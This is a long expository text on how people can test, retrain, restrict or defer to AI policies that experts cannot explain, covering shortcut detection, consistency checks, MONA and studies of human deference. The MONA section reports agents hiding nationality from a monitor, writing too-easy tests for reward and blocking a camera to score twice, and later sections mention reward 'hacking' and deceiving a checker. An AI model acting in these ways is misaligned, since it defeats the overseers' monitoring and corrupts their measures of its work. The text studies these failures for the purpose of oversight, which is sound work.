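Real tests are often not independent. A COVID-19 classifier that guesses a patient's sex could benefit from that guess at many hospitals. If everything that passes at the first hospital also passes at the second, the probability that the policy is a discovery stays at 53%. If 60% of the shortcuts that survive the first test also survive the second, and discoveries still pass 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 63%. An overseer gains more from testing for different weaknesses, such as by using an external hospital and then edited images, than from repeating one kind of test.

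The share of shortcuts that pass a test is hard to know, but researchers can estimate it by planting shortcuts and counting how many the test catches. Bolaños and colleagues did this for a method that describes in words the cues an audio classifier uses. The method masks short stretches of sound to find the ones that affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe those stretches, and a language model condenses the descriptions into a few concepts, keeping only concepts that came from at least three of the six models.

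The method exposed three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned and raised no false alarm about the clock. For the fourth, in the bird classifier, it produced only "continuous sound", which an overseer might not have recognised as wind. A shortcut therefore had about a one in four chance of getting past this inspection, close to the invented 20%, but four shortcuts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

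### Checking answers when nobody knows the right one

Most of these tests need a right answer to compare with, which people may not have when a system is better than they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose testing whether a system's answers fit together. They look for rules of the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\big)$$

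Here $P$ is a relation between inputs that people can verify, and $Q$ is a relation the right answers must then satisfy. For example, if a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. A program that evaluates the two versions differently is wrong about at least one of them, though the check doesn't reveal which.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They compared pairs of evaluations that should have matched or nearly matched. The table gives the share of positions in which the two differed by more than each amount.

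| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 (0.09%) of the 200,000 rotated or reflected boards. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved positions to make Leela contradict itself found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling.

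The method also works outside games. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model OpenAI has since replaced, whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, its answer changed from denying bail to granting it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that passing such checks does not show that a system is right. This matters especially for a policy that ignores inputs, because ignoring something is a reliable way to be consistent. A chess program that evaluated every position as zero would pass all four checks, and a network that misjudged every loop of stones the same way would pass a mirror test. An overseer therefore also needs checks in which the right answer changes.

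*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happens. The paper used the size of this guaranteed profit as one measure of inconsistency, and compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, on questions whose answers were already known.

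Some of the ten checks had a correlation of more than 0.9 with accuracy, including the rule that the chance of $P$, times the chance of $Q$ given $P$, must equal the chance of both. Others barely predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised for, but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Perhaps better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, without the consistency causing the accuracy.

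### Turning an unexplained signal into a hypothesis

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) propose a way to turn an unexplained signal, like the knee pain network's, into a hypothesis that people can test. They demonstrate it on American judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial.

By law, a judge's decision to jail a defendant before trial should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Known influences, including age, sex, race and how trustworthy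 a face looks, together with people's guesses about who would be jailed, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

A saliency map would not have helped much. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicted age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would show which parts of a face affected the prediction, but not what changes to them would raise or lower it. They instead used a second network to alter mug shots gradually, keeping each face realistic while raising or lowering its predicted chance of jail. For one face, that chance rose from 13% to 41%.

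Ludwig and Mullainathan showed pairs of these images to 54 people, who tried to pick the face with the higher predicted chance and received feedback. Their accuracy started close to random guessing and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When the participants then described the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person looked. The researchers left this step to outsiders because they might have seen whatever they hoped to find.

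Another 343 people, who did not see the altered images, rated real mug shots for grooming. Their ratings were related to both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions. When Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, participants named a second feature, a fuller face. Judges were less likely to jail people who were well-groomed or had fuller faces.

These results are a starting point for research on judges. The two new features and the known influences together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the data come from one county. The correlation doesn't establish that grooming sways judges, though an experiment gives some support. People playing the role of a judge were more likely to jail defendants whose pictures the researchers had randomly altered to look less groomed or less full-faced. The procedure also cannot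 find a feature that people have no words for.

Researchers could apply the same approach to knees by generating pairs of X-rays that differ in predicted pain, asking radiologists to name the difference, and having other radiologists look for it in patients elsewhere. The difference might turn out to be a shortcut. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that their altered images could show a different background if both backgrounds and jailing rates varied by place. Similarly, pairs generated from the beer network might show the marks of a particular clinic.

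### Patterns that are neither errors nor discoveries

People may be unable to see some of the patterns a network uses. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody notices, yet a network calls it a gibbon. This looks like a plain error. But Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network entirely on pictures altered in this way, with labels that looked wrong to people, and it could then classify ordinary pictures reliably. The invisible patterns must have contained useful information. (A critic replied that the information had leaked from the first network through the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but argued that only the invisible patterns could have carried it.)

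The network may not have discovered anything about pandas. Philosophers of science also recognise artefacts, which are reliable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, and a listener who doesn't know why might conclude that the horn has changed. Someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

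An artefact can be informative for one purpose and misleading for another. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, however many waves they add. The overshoot correctly marks the time of the jump but exaggerates its height. In a heart recording, it might help a doctor time the beats but cause a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

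The knee network's signal could be of this kind. If it came from the way patients stood, for example, it could help a doctor estimate pain but would not help a surgeon decide what to repair. Someone would have to find out where the signal came from, because better prediction alone would not show which kind it was.

One way to look for artefacts is to train several kinds of model and give more weight to patterns that appear in all of them. This can rule out a peculiarity of one training method but not a coincidence in the data. Delfosse and colleagues trained Pong agents with two different learning algorithms, and both sets of agents failed when the opponent disappeared.

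## What happens when training forces a policy to use the expected input

An overseer can retrain a policy that ignores an input experts call essential. Retraining can remove the cue the policy relies on instead, penalise its use, add cases in which the cue misleads, or change which actions are rewarded. This removes a shortcut if the experts are right about the input, but otherwise it may remove a working method they didn't know about. The policy may also learn to respond to the input when someone checks, while still basing its decisions on something else.

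### Deleting the proxy

Deletion worked for the Pong agents, which could play without the opponent in their list of objects, but it worked badly for the beer networks, which switched to other cues. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that deleting a spurious feature can also lower accuracy, even when each outcome occurs equally often with each value of the feature.

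This can happen because a large model can fit its training data in many ways, and deleting a feature changes which fit training produces. In an invented example, the outcome is $z_1 + z_2$, the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2$, and $z_2$ is zero in every training case. A linear model that fits the data with the smallest weights splits the weight equally between $z_1$ and $s$, so it predicts $z_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}z_2$. Without $s$, it predicts $z_1$, which is further from the truth whenever $z_2$ is not zero. If $s$ were $z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_2$, deleting it would make those predictions more accurate.

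Khani and Liang also found that deleting one spurious feature can make a model more susceptible to others. A different training procedure avoided the loss of overall accuracy in their experiments, so that loss is not inevitable.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, keep the suspect feature but discourage the model from using it. Experts mark the features that should be irrelevant in each training case, and the model minimises

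$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

$y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if experts marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$. The derivative measures how much the model's output responds to a small change in that feature. The last term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

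One test of this used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network reached on digits without squares.

The penalty does not make a model use any particular input. Ross and colleagues considered requiring a strong response to relevant features, but a model that is sure of its answer should often respond little to small changes, and nobody knows in advance how strong the response should be. Choosing $\lambda_1$ is also hard, because held-out data from the same source contain the same squares, so a model that uses them scores better. The team recommends a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size.

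Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out a weakness in the penalty. A network's response to a feature can be tiny at a training example and large very close to it. They therefore penalise the largest response anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert \xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

where $m$ marks the irrelevant features, $\xi$ is a change to them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so one version tries random changes and another calculates an upper limit.

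The table shows the results on the digits and on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, so a network could use the patch to rule out cancer. The three groups of lesions were malignant, benign with a patch, and benign without a patch.

| Training | Digits, average accuracy | Lesions, average of the groups | Lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
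| Ordinary | 63.9% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Penalty from 2017 | 92.2% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| New penalty, random changes | 93.3% | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| New penalty, upper limit | 97.0% | 85.4% | 71.5% |

The 2017 penalty raised accuracy on the worst group of lesions by 11 percentage points, but judging by the figures, average accuracy on the other two groups fell from about 97% to 77%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. The new penalties improved both measures, so the drop came from the 2017 penalty rather than from ignoring the patch.

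### Adding cases in which the cues disagree

An overseer can also change the training examples. *CAST* (2025) takes existing recordings of robots and uses a vision-language model to generate other instructions for the same scene, with actions to match, so the scene alone no longer determines what the robot should do. Models trained with the added labels succeeded about twice as often at both navigation and handling objects as equivalent models trained without them, and no further human demonstrations were needed. MESA does something similar by building new scenes, which is more work.

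*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate training cases without asking experts which cue is right. If a network recognises a swan mainly by its head, the method finds and obscures that region and trains the network to answer "swan" anyway, so that it also learns to use the neck and wings. This raised the accuracy of CLIP, an image model, by 5.7% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. The method adds to the evidence the policy already uses, so it is less likely to destroy a useful cue the policy has discovered. But if the obscured region held the only real evidence, the network would learn to guess from the background. The method tries to prevent this by rejecting masks that remove too much of the object.

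In medicine, the misleading cues may be too numerous to list. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the misleading cue. A "student" network then learns from the large, flawed dataset while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many tests, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data. The method relies on experts' judgement to choose the teacher's images, so it could also steer the student away from a real sign of disease that those images happen to lack.

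### Rewarding only plans the overseer understands

These methods mostly address a policy that uses the wrong evidence for a single answer. An agent that takes several steps can also set up a trick in one step and benefit from it in another. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to prevent this even if the overseer cannot detect the trick.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a$ in situation $s_i$ with the reward $r$ it earns at once and with everything that follows:

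$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what follows, so an action that turns out to be useful for reasons the overseer can't foresee gets no extra reward.

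In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

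In another experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were correct but too easy, so its programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with another box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's published data that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases. MONA with a perfect overseer never led to the trick and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model. The best version also produced no tricks, but the agent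 usually failed the task and showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the result is weak evidence of how safe or capable a fully trained agent would be.

The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on the nationality. An overseer who approves whatever turned out well brings back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

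Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA will also fail to learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people didn't expect it to be good. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 would probably have been just as hard to learn if the grandmaster who preferred e3 had been the overseer.

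An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If $r^A$ equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as the expert. But the agent finds only improvements that work when the expert continues, so it may rate a move as worthless if the move needs a follow-up the expert wouldn't choose.

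None of the three experiments included a good strategy that the overseer could not understand, so how much this reduces performance is still a matter of argument. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. They expect the tradeoff to change as agents become better at hiding what they do.

### Responding to an input without relying on it

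The loan agent shows that a policy can pass a check and still base its decision on what the check was meant to exclude. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded it indirectly, so the penalty probably didn't teach the agent to hide it.

Models that answer questions about photographs provide further evidence. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train a network to respond to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. The common answers in the test set differed from those in the training set, so a network that guessed from the question alone would do badly. One method, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, apparently by making the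 network use the relevant parts of the picture.

But accuracy was 48.0% when the team trained the network to respond to irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random ones. A penalty that pushed the network towards rejecting every possible answer, right or wrong, did slightly better, at 48.9%. The training had helped by weakening the network's habit of guessing from the question. Networks trained on the relevant regions did respond to them more than the others did, but this gained them no accuracy. Even then, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. (That measurement uses the network's sensitivity to small changes, so it shares some of the weaknesses of saliency maps.)

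Training a model directly to respond to an image can go wrong in another way. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, leave the reward for correct answers unchanged but add this term to the objective that training maximises:

$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(o\mid q, I)\,\big\Vert\,\pi(o\mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big]$$

The term measures how much the probabilities of an answer $o$ to question $q$ change when most of the image $I$ is hidden, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A model can increase it by reading the image better, but also by producing nonsense when the image is hidden. The term has no upper limit, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model may "hack" it until performance collapses. They prevent this by also penalising randomness in the answers.

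With that safeguard, average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 4.4 to 5.5% in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, they rose by 17.5%, but the comparison model had collapsed during training. Errors in reading the image fell by 30.5%. This is better evidence than the size of the response because the team inspected the errors by hand.

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a second model to check a vision-language model's claims about images. The number of false claims the checker found fell early in training and then levelled off. The researchers argue that a policy deceiving the checker would have driven the number down continuously. But a policy that had learned to get a few kinds of false claim past the checker could produce the same curve. People would have to check a sample of the claims to rule this out.

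### When the experts are wrong

Ghitu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the experts' markings. Enlarging the marked areas, so that training suppressed real evidence too, did the most damage to the worst group's accuracy, while shrinking them had little effect. An overseer who is unsure how much to mark should therefore mark too little rather than too much.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested HINT on a test set where the common answers were the same as in training. It lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, because guessing from the question still helped. Whether to accept such a loss depends on how long the training pattern will hold.

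These experiments measured the loss of ordinary useful information. They did not test whether the same training would remove a discovery that experts had rejected. The argument that it would is plausible, because the penalty depends only on what the experts marked, whether or not they were right.

Ross and colleagues offer a method for cases where experts don't know the right reasons. It trains one model, identifies the features that model responds to most, and trains another with a penalty for using them. Repeating this gives several models that rely on different evidence for experts to compare. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, although nobody had marked the squares. More rounds are not always better, since some later models started using the squares again.

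Keeping the original policy also lets researchers test the experts. Suppose they retrained the knee network to respond only to features that radiologists record, then tried both versions on patients from unrelated hospitals. Patients report their own pain, so the comparison wouldn't depend on radiologists' judgment. If the original still predicted pain better, the radiologists' list would probably be missing something. If the retrained version did better, the original had probably relied on a shortcut.

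### Restricting use instead of retraining

An overseer can instead leave the policy unchanged and limit where it acts, which preserves whatever the policy has learned, including any shortcut. Farquhar and colleagues describe restricting an agent to a well-understood setting or to low-risk actions. For example, a system that manages work in a data centre could choose freely within limits that engineers know to be safe.

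Restricting which cases a policy handles makes sense when people can predict its failures, as with a drug model that receives only the ligand. This would have been riskier for the 1990s pneumonia network, because nobody could have listed which patients to exclude besides those with asthma.

Restriction also fails if other people control which cases the policy encounters. For example, KataGo's owners can't stop an opponent from building a loop of stones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents usually have many ways to reach the same result, so a list of forbidden actions is likely to miss some. They regard restriction as a sensible precaution for such agents, but not enough by itself.

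## When to act on a policy that experts cannot explain

Even when the policy is used only in a restricted range of cases, someone must decide whether to follow it when experts disagree with it. Following it may mean deference, which is acting on a system's judgement instead of one's own without being able to check its reasons.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy is right, $G$ the gain from following it if it is right, and $L$ the loss if it is wrong. Both are measured against what would happen if people followed the experts. Following the policy is better on average if $pG > (1-p)L$, or

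$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The overseer needs to be more than 50% sure if the loss would equal the gain, and more than 90% sure if the loss would be nine times the gain. In an earlier illustration, two independent tests gave 84% confidence, which is enough only if the loss is less than about five times the gain.

Overseers have to estimate the probability by testing the policy, because the policy's own confidence can be badly wrong, as KataGo's was when it lost to opponents that built loops.

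### How safeguards change the threshold

A wrong drug dose usually does less harm than a mistaken knee replacement, because a doctor can correct the dose within hours but can't undo the surgery. A person who reviews the policy's decisions can also reduce the loss. The table starts with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, and assumes that each mistake the reviewer catches still causes a loss of 1.

| Safeguard | Gain | Loss | Threshold |
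|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Reviewer catches 80% of mistakes | 1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| Same, but also blocks 30% of good decisions | 0.7 | 2.6 | 79% |
| Reviewer catches 20% of mistakes | 1 | 7.4 | 88% |

A reviewer who accepts nearly everything therefore provides almost no protection, and one who often intervenes wastes some of the benefit.

Trying the policy on a few cases first can lower the threshold much further. Suppose a hospital uses it for 1% of patients, learns for certain whether it works, and extends it to everyone only if it does. A bad policy then does 0.09 units of harm instead of 9, while a good one still brings 1 unit of benefit in total. The trial is worth running if the policy has more than about an 8% chance of being right. But a trial rarely gives a certain answer. If the policy harms only a small group, such as pneumonia patients with asthma, a trial on 1% of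 patients may include too few of them to reveal the harm.

### When people overrule too often

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing experts with formulas and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

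Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Meehl worried that experts would too often claim such exceptions, treating weak impressions as decisive facts.

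Cook County Hospital in Chicago tested a rule for assessing chest pain that left out much of what doctors considered important. The rule used an electrocardiogram, blood pressure, signs of fluid in the lungs and whether the patient had unstable heart disease. It did not use smoking, diabetes or family history, which affect the risk of heart disease over many years but may add little to a prediction about the next few days once the electrocardiogram is known.

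Brendan Reilly and colleagues reported the results in 2002. Of the patients who turned out to have no major complications, doctors sent 36% to less intensive units after the hospital introduced the rule, up from 21% before. Of those who did have complications, doctors sent 94% to suitably intensive care, compared with 89% before, a difference that chance could explain. The study compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

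In the 2018 paper *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied what happens when managers overrule a hiring test. The test rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs at 15 firms. Introducing it made new employees stay about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired employees who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues looked for evidence that these managers gained productivity in exchange, and found none.

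Judges' decisions are harder to assess, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by comparing judges with similar cases. When judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

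An overseer can ask for each person's record of overrides instead of trusting or distrusting experts as a group. Someone who overrules a policy 200 times and does worse than it would have done has probably been mistaking ordinary cases for exceptions.

The broken-leg argument also helps in judging a policy that ignores an input. If the input varied normally in a good test, the policy's score already reflects any errors caused by ignoring it. A doctor who says "but this patient smokes" is therefore usually raising something the test already covered. The objection is stronger if the fact is rare and clearly decisive, like the drug allergy in the first section. It is also stronger if acting on the policy would change the conditions it was tested under, as sending home pneumonia patients with asthma would have done.

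### When people defer too readily

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was wrong. In two experiments, 223 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. They read that an AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but these labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient recovered.

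| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, high-sensitivity label | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, low-sensitivity label | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, high-sensitivity label | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, low-sensitivity label | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both labels | 50 | 0 |

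The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the high-sensitivity label and rated it more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

The doctors in the first experiment may have been partly reasonable to follow the label. A typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, the difference between two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so one doctor's experience couldn't rule out a substantial difference. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and could have assumed that someone had validated the system.

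The second result is harder to defend. When 70% of untreated patients recover, a drug can raise the recovery rate by at most 30 points. Vinas and colleagues define the right answer as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment, but the doctors' ratings were 47 and 68. Perhaps some doctors rated the recovery rate among treated patients instead. That would fit the ratings for the high-sensitivity label, which were close to 70 in both experiments, but it wouldn't explain why the labels made a difference.

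Neither experiment had a group whose labels came from a human or had no stated source. An earlier study by the same team found similar results with members of the public and labels not attributed to AI. So the doctors may have been deferring to a classification rather than to AI in particular. In the first experiment, participants who considered the system more reliable, or liked AI more, were not measurably more influenced by it.

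In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice presented as coming from an AI system. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses in everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%. Incorrect advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A reviewer who reacted this way would be a poor safeguard, because the policy's mistakes would make the reviewer more confident.

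People working without AI advice often avoid these mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified simulated tissue samples, including ten of a kind that the AI system got wrong. Participants who saw its advice misclassified 2.21 of the ten on average, compared with 0.69 for those working alone.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested an obvious remedy on the same kind of task. The table gives the error rate on samples where the system's advice was wrong. In the second phase, participants no longer received advice.

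| Group | With advice | Afterwards, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Advice and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No advice in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference while the advice was on the screen but had more effect afterwards, when people who had not been warned still made the system's mistakes about a quarter of the time.

These results seem to conflict with the studies of managers and judges, but people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. The managers and judges had their own opinions about the person in front of them, whereas the doctors in the experiments were given an invented disease and a label. People may be more likely to overrule advice when they feel expert, which would be sensible if they judged their own expertise accurately.

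### Whether trust requires an explanation

In the 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine already relies on treatments it can't explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London thinks requiring an explanation could deprive patients of accurate systems, and that overseers should instead require good evidence that a system does a specific task well.

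A convincing explanation can also lead doctors to use a harmful treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a randomised trial of two such drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

But the analogy with aspirin is limited, because researchers gave aspirin to some patients and not others, and so tested the decision that doctors would later make. Researchers tested the pneumonia models and the AI Clinician only on records of what doctors had already decided. London's argument supports using an unexplained policy that has passed a trial comparable to aspirin's, but few of the medical systems in the earlier sections had been through one.

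Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions. Attaching an explanation to such a model does not solve the problem, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, and the readable pneumonia model from 2015 supports her view.

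The best reply to Rudin is that readable models do perform worse on some tasks. Stockfish, for example, was much weaker with only its experts' formula than with its network. If a hospital faced a gap that large between a readable model and an unreadable one, insisting on the readable model would harm patients. Rudin's position is therefore most convincing where someone has tried to build a readable model and found that it does as well. The threshold applies where the readable model does worse, and $G$ then includes the difference in performance.

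Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people can be justified in trusting a system's results if the method that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow its internal steps. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software against its specification, comparisons of its results with reality, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, and its record of successes and failures. They add that whether a doctor should act on a result also depends on the patient's values and the possible harms.

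It is hard to decide which cases a policy's record covers. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not cover opponents that built loops of stones, and the 1990s pneumonia network's record did not cover patients whom doctors sent home. An overseer who relies on a record has to check that it comes from the kind of decision at hand, and an explanation can help with that check even if it isn't required for trust.

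### Whether an authority's judgement replaces one's own

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human authorities. In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski holds that when I have good grounds to think someone is more likely than I am to be right, that person's belief should replace my own reasons instead of being added to them. If I follow a better judge only when the reasoning persuades me, I will sometimes reject that person's judgment, and I will usually be wrong when I do. Arnon Keren similarly argues that trusting people means giving up precautions against their being wrong.

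Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons cannot tell when a trusted authority is saying something absurd or harmful. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with everything else we know. Zagzebski can reply that the authority's view replaces only our reasons about the question itself, so evidence that the authority is dishonest or is speaking outside its field still counts. But an absurd answer is often the first evidence that something has gone wrong with the authority.

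To see when the disagreement matters, suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, an expert 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Share of cases | Probability that the policy is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66% | 95% |
| They disagree | 34% | 79% |

Even when the policy and the expert disagree, the policy is more likely to be right, so both views recommend the policy if the overseer must follow one or the other. But the overseer may also be able to keep to the usual practice. If acting on a wrong answer does five times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the overseer should act only when the answer is more than 83% likely to be right. Under Zagzebski's view, applied mechanically, that probability stays at 90% whatever the expert thinks, so the overseer acts every time and gains an average of 0.40 per case, counting the benefit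 of a right answer as 1. An overseer who weighs both opinions acts only when they agree, and gains 0.48. If a wrong answer did only three times as much harm, the threshold would be 75% and the two approaches would recommend the same actions.

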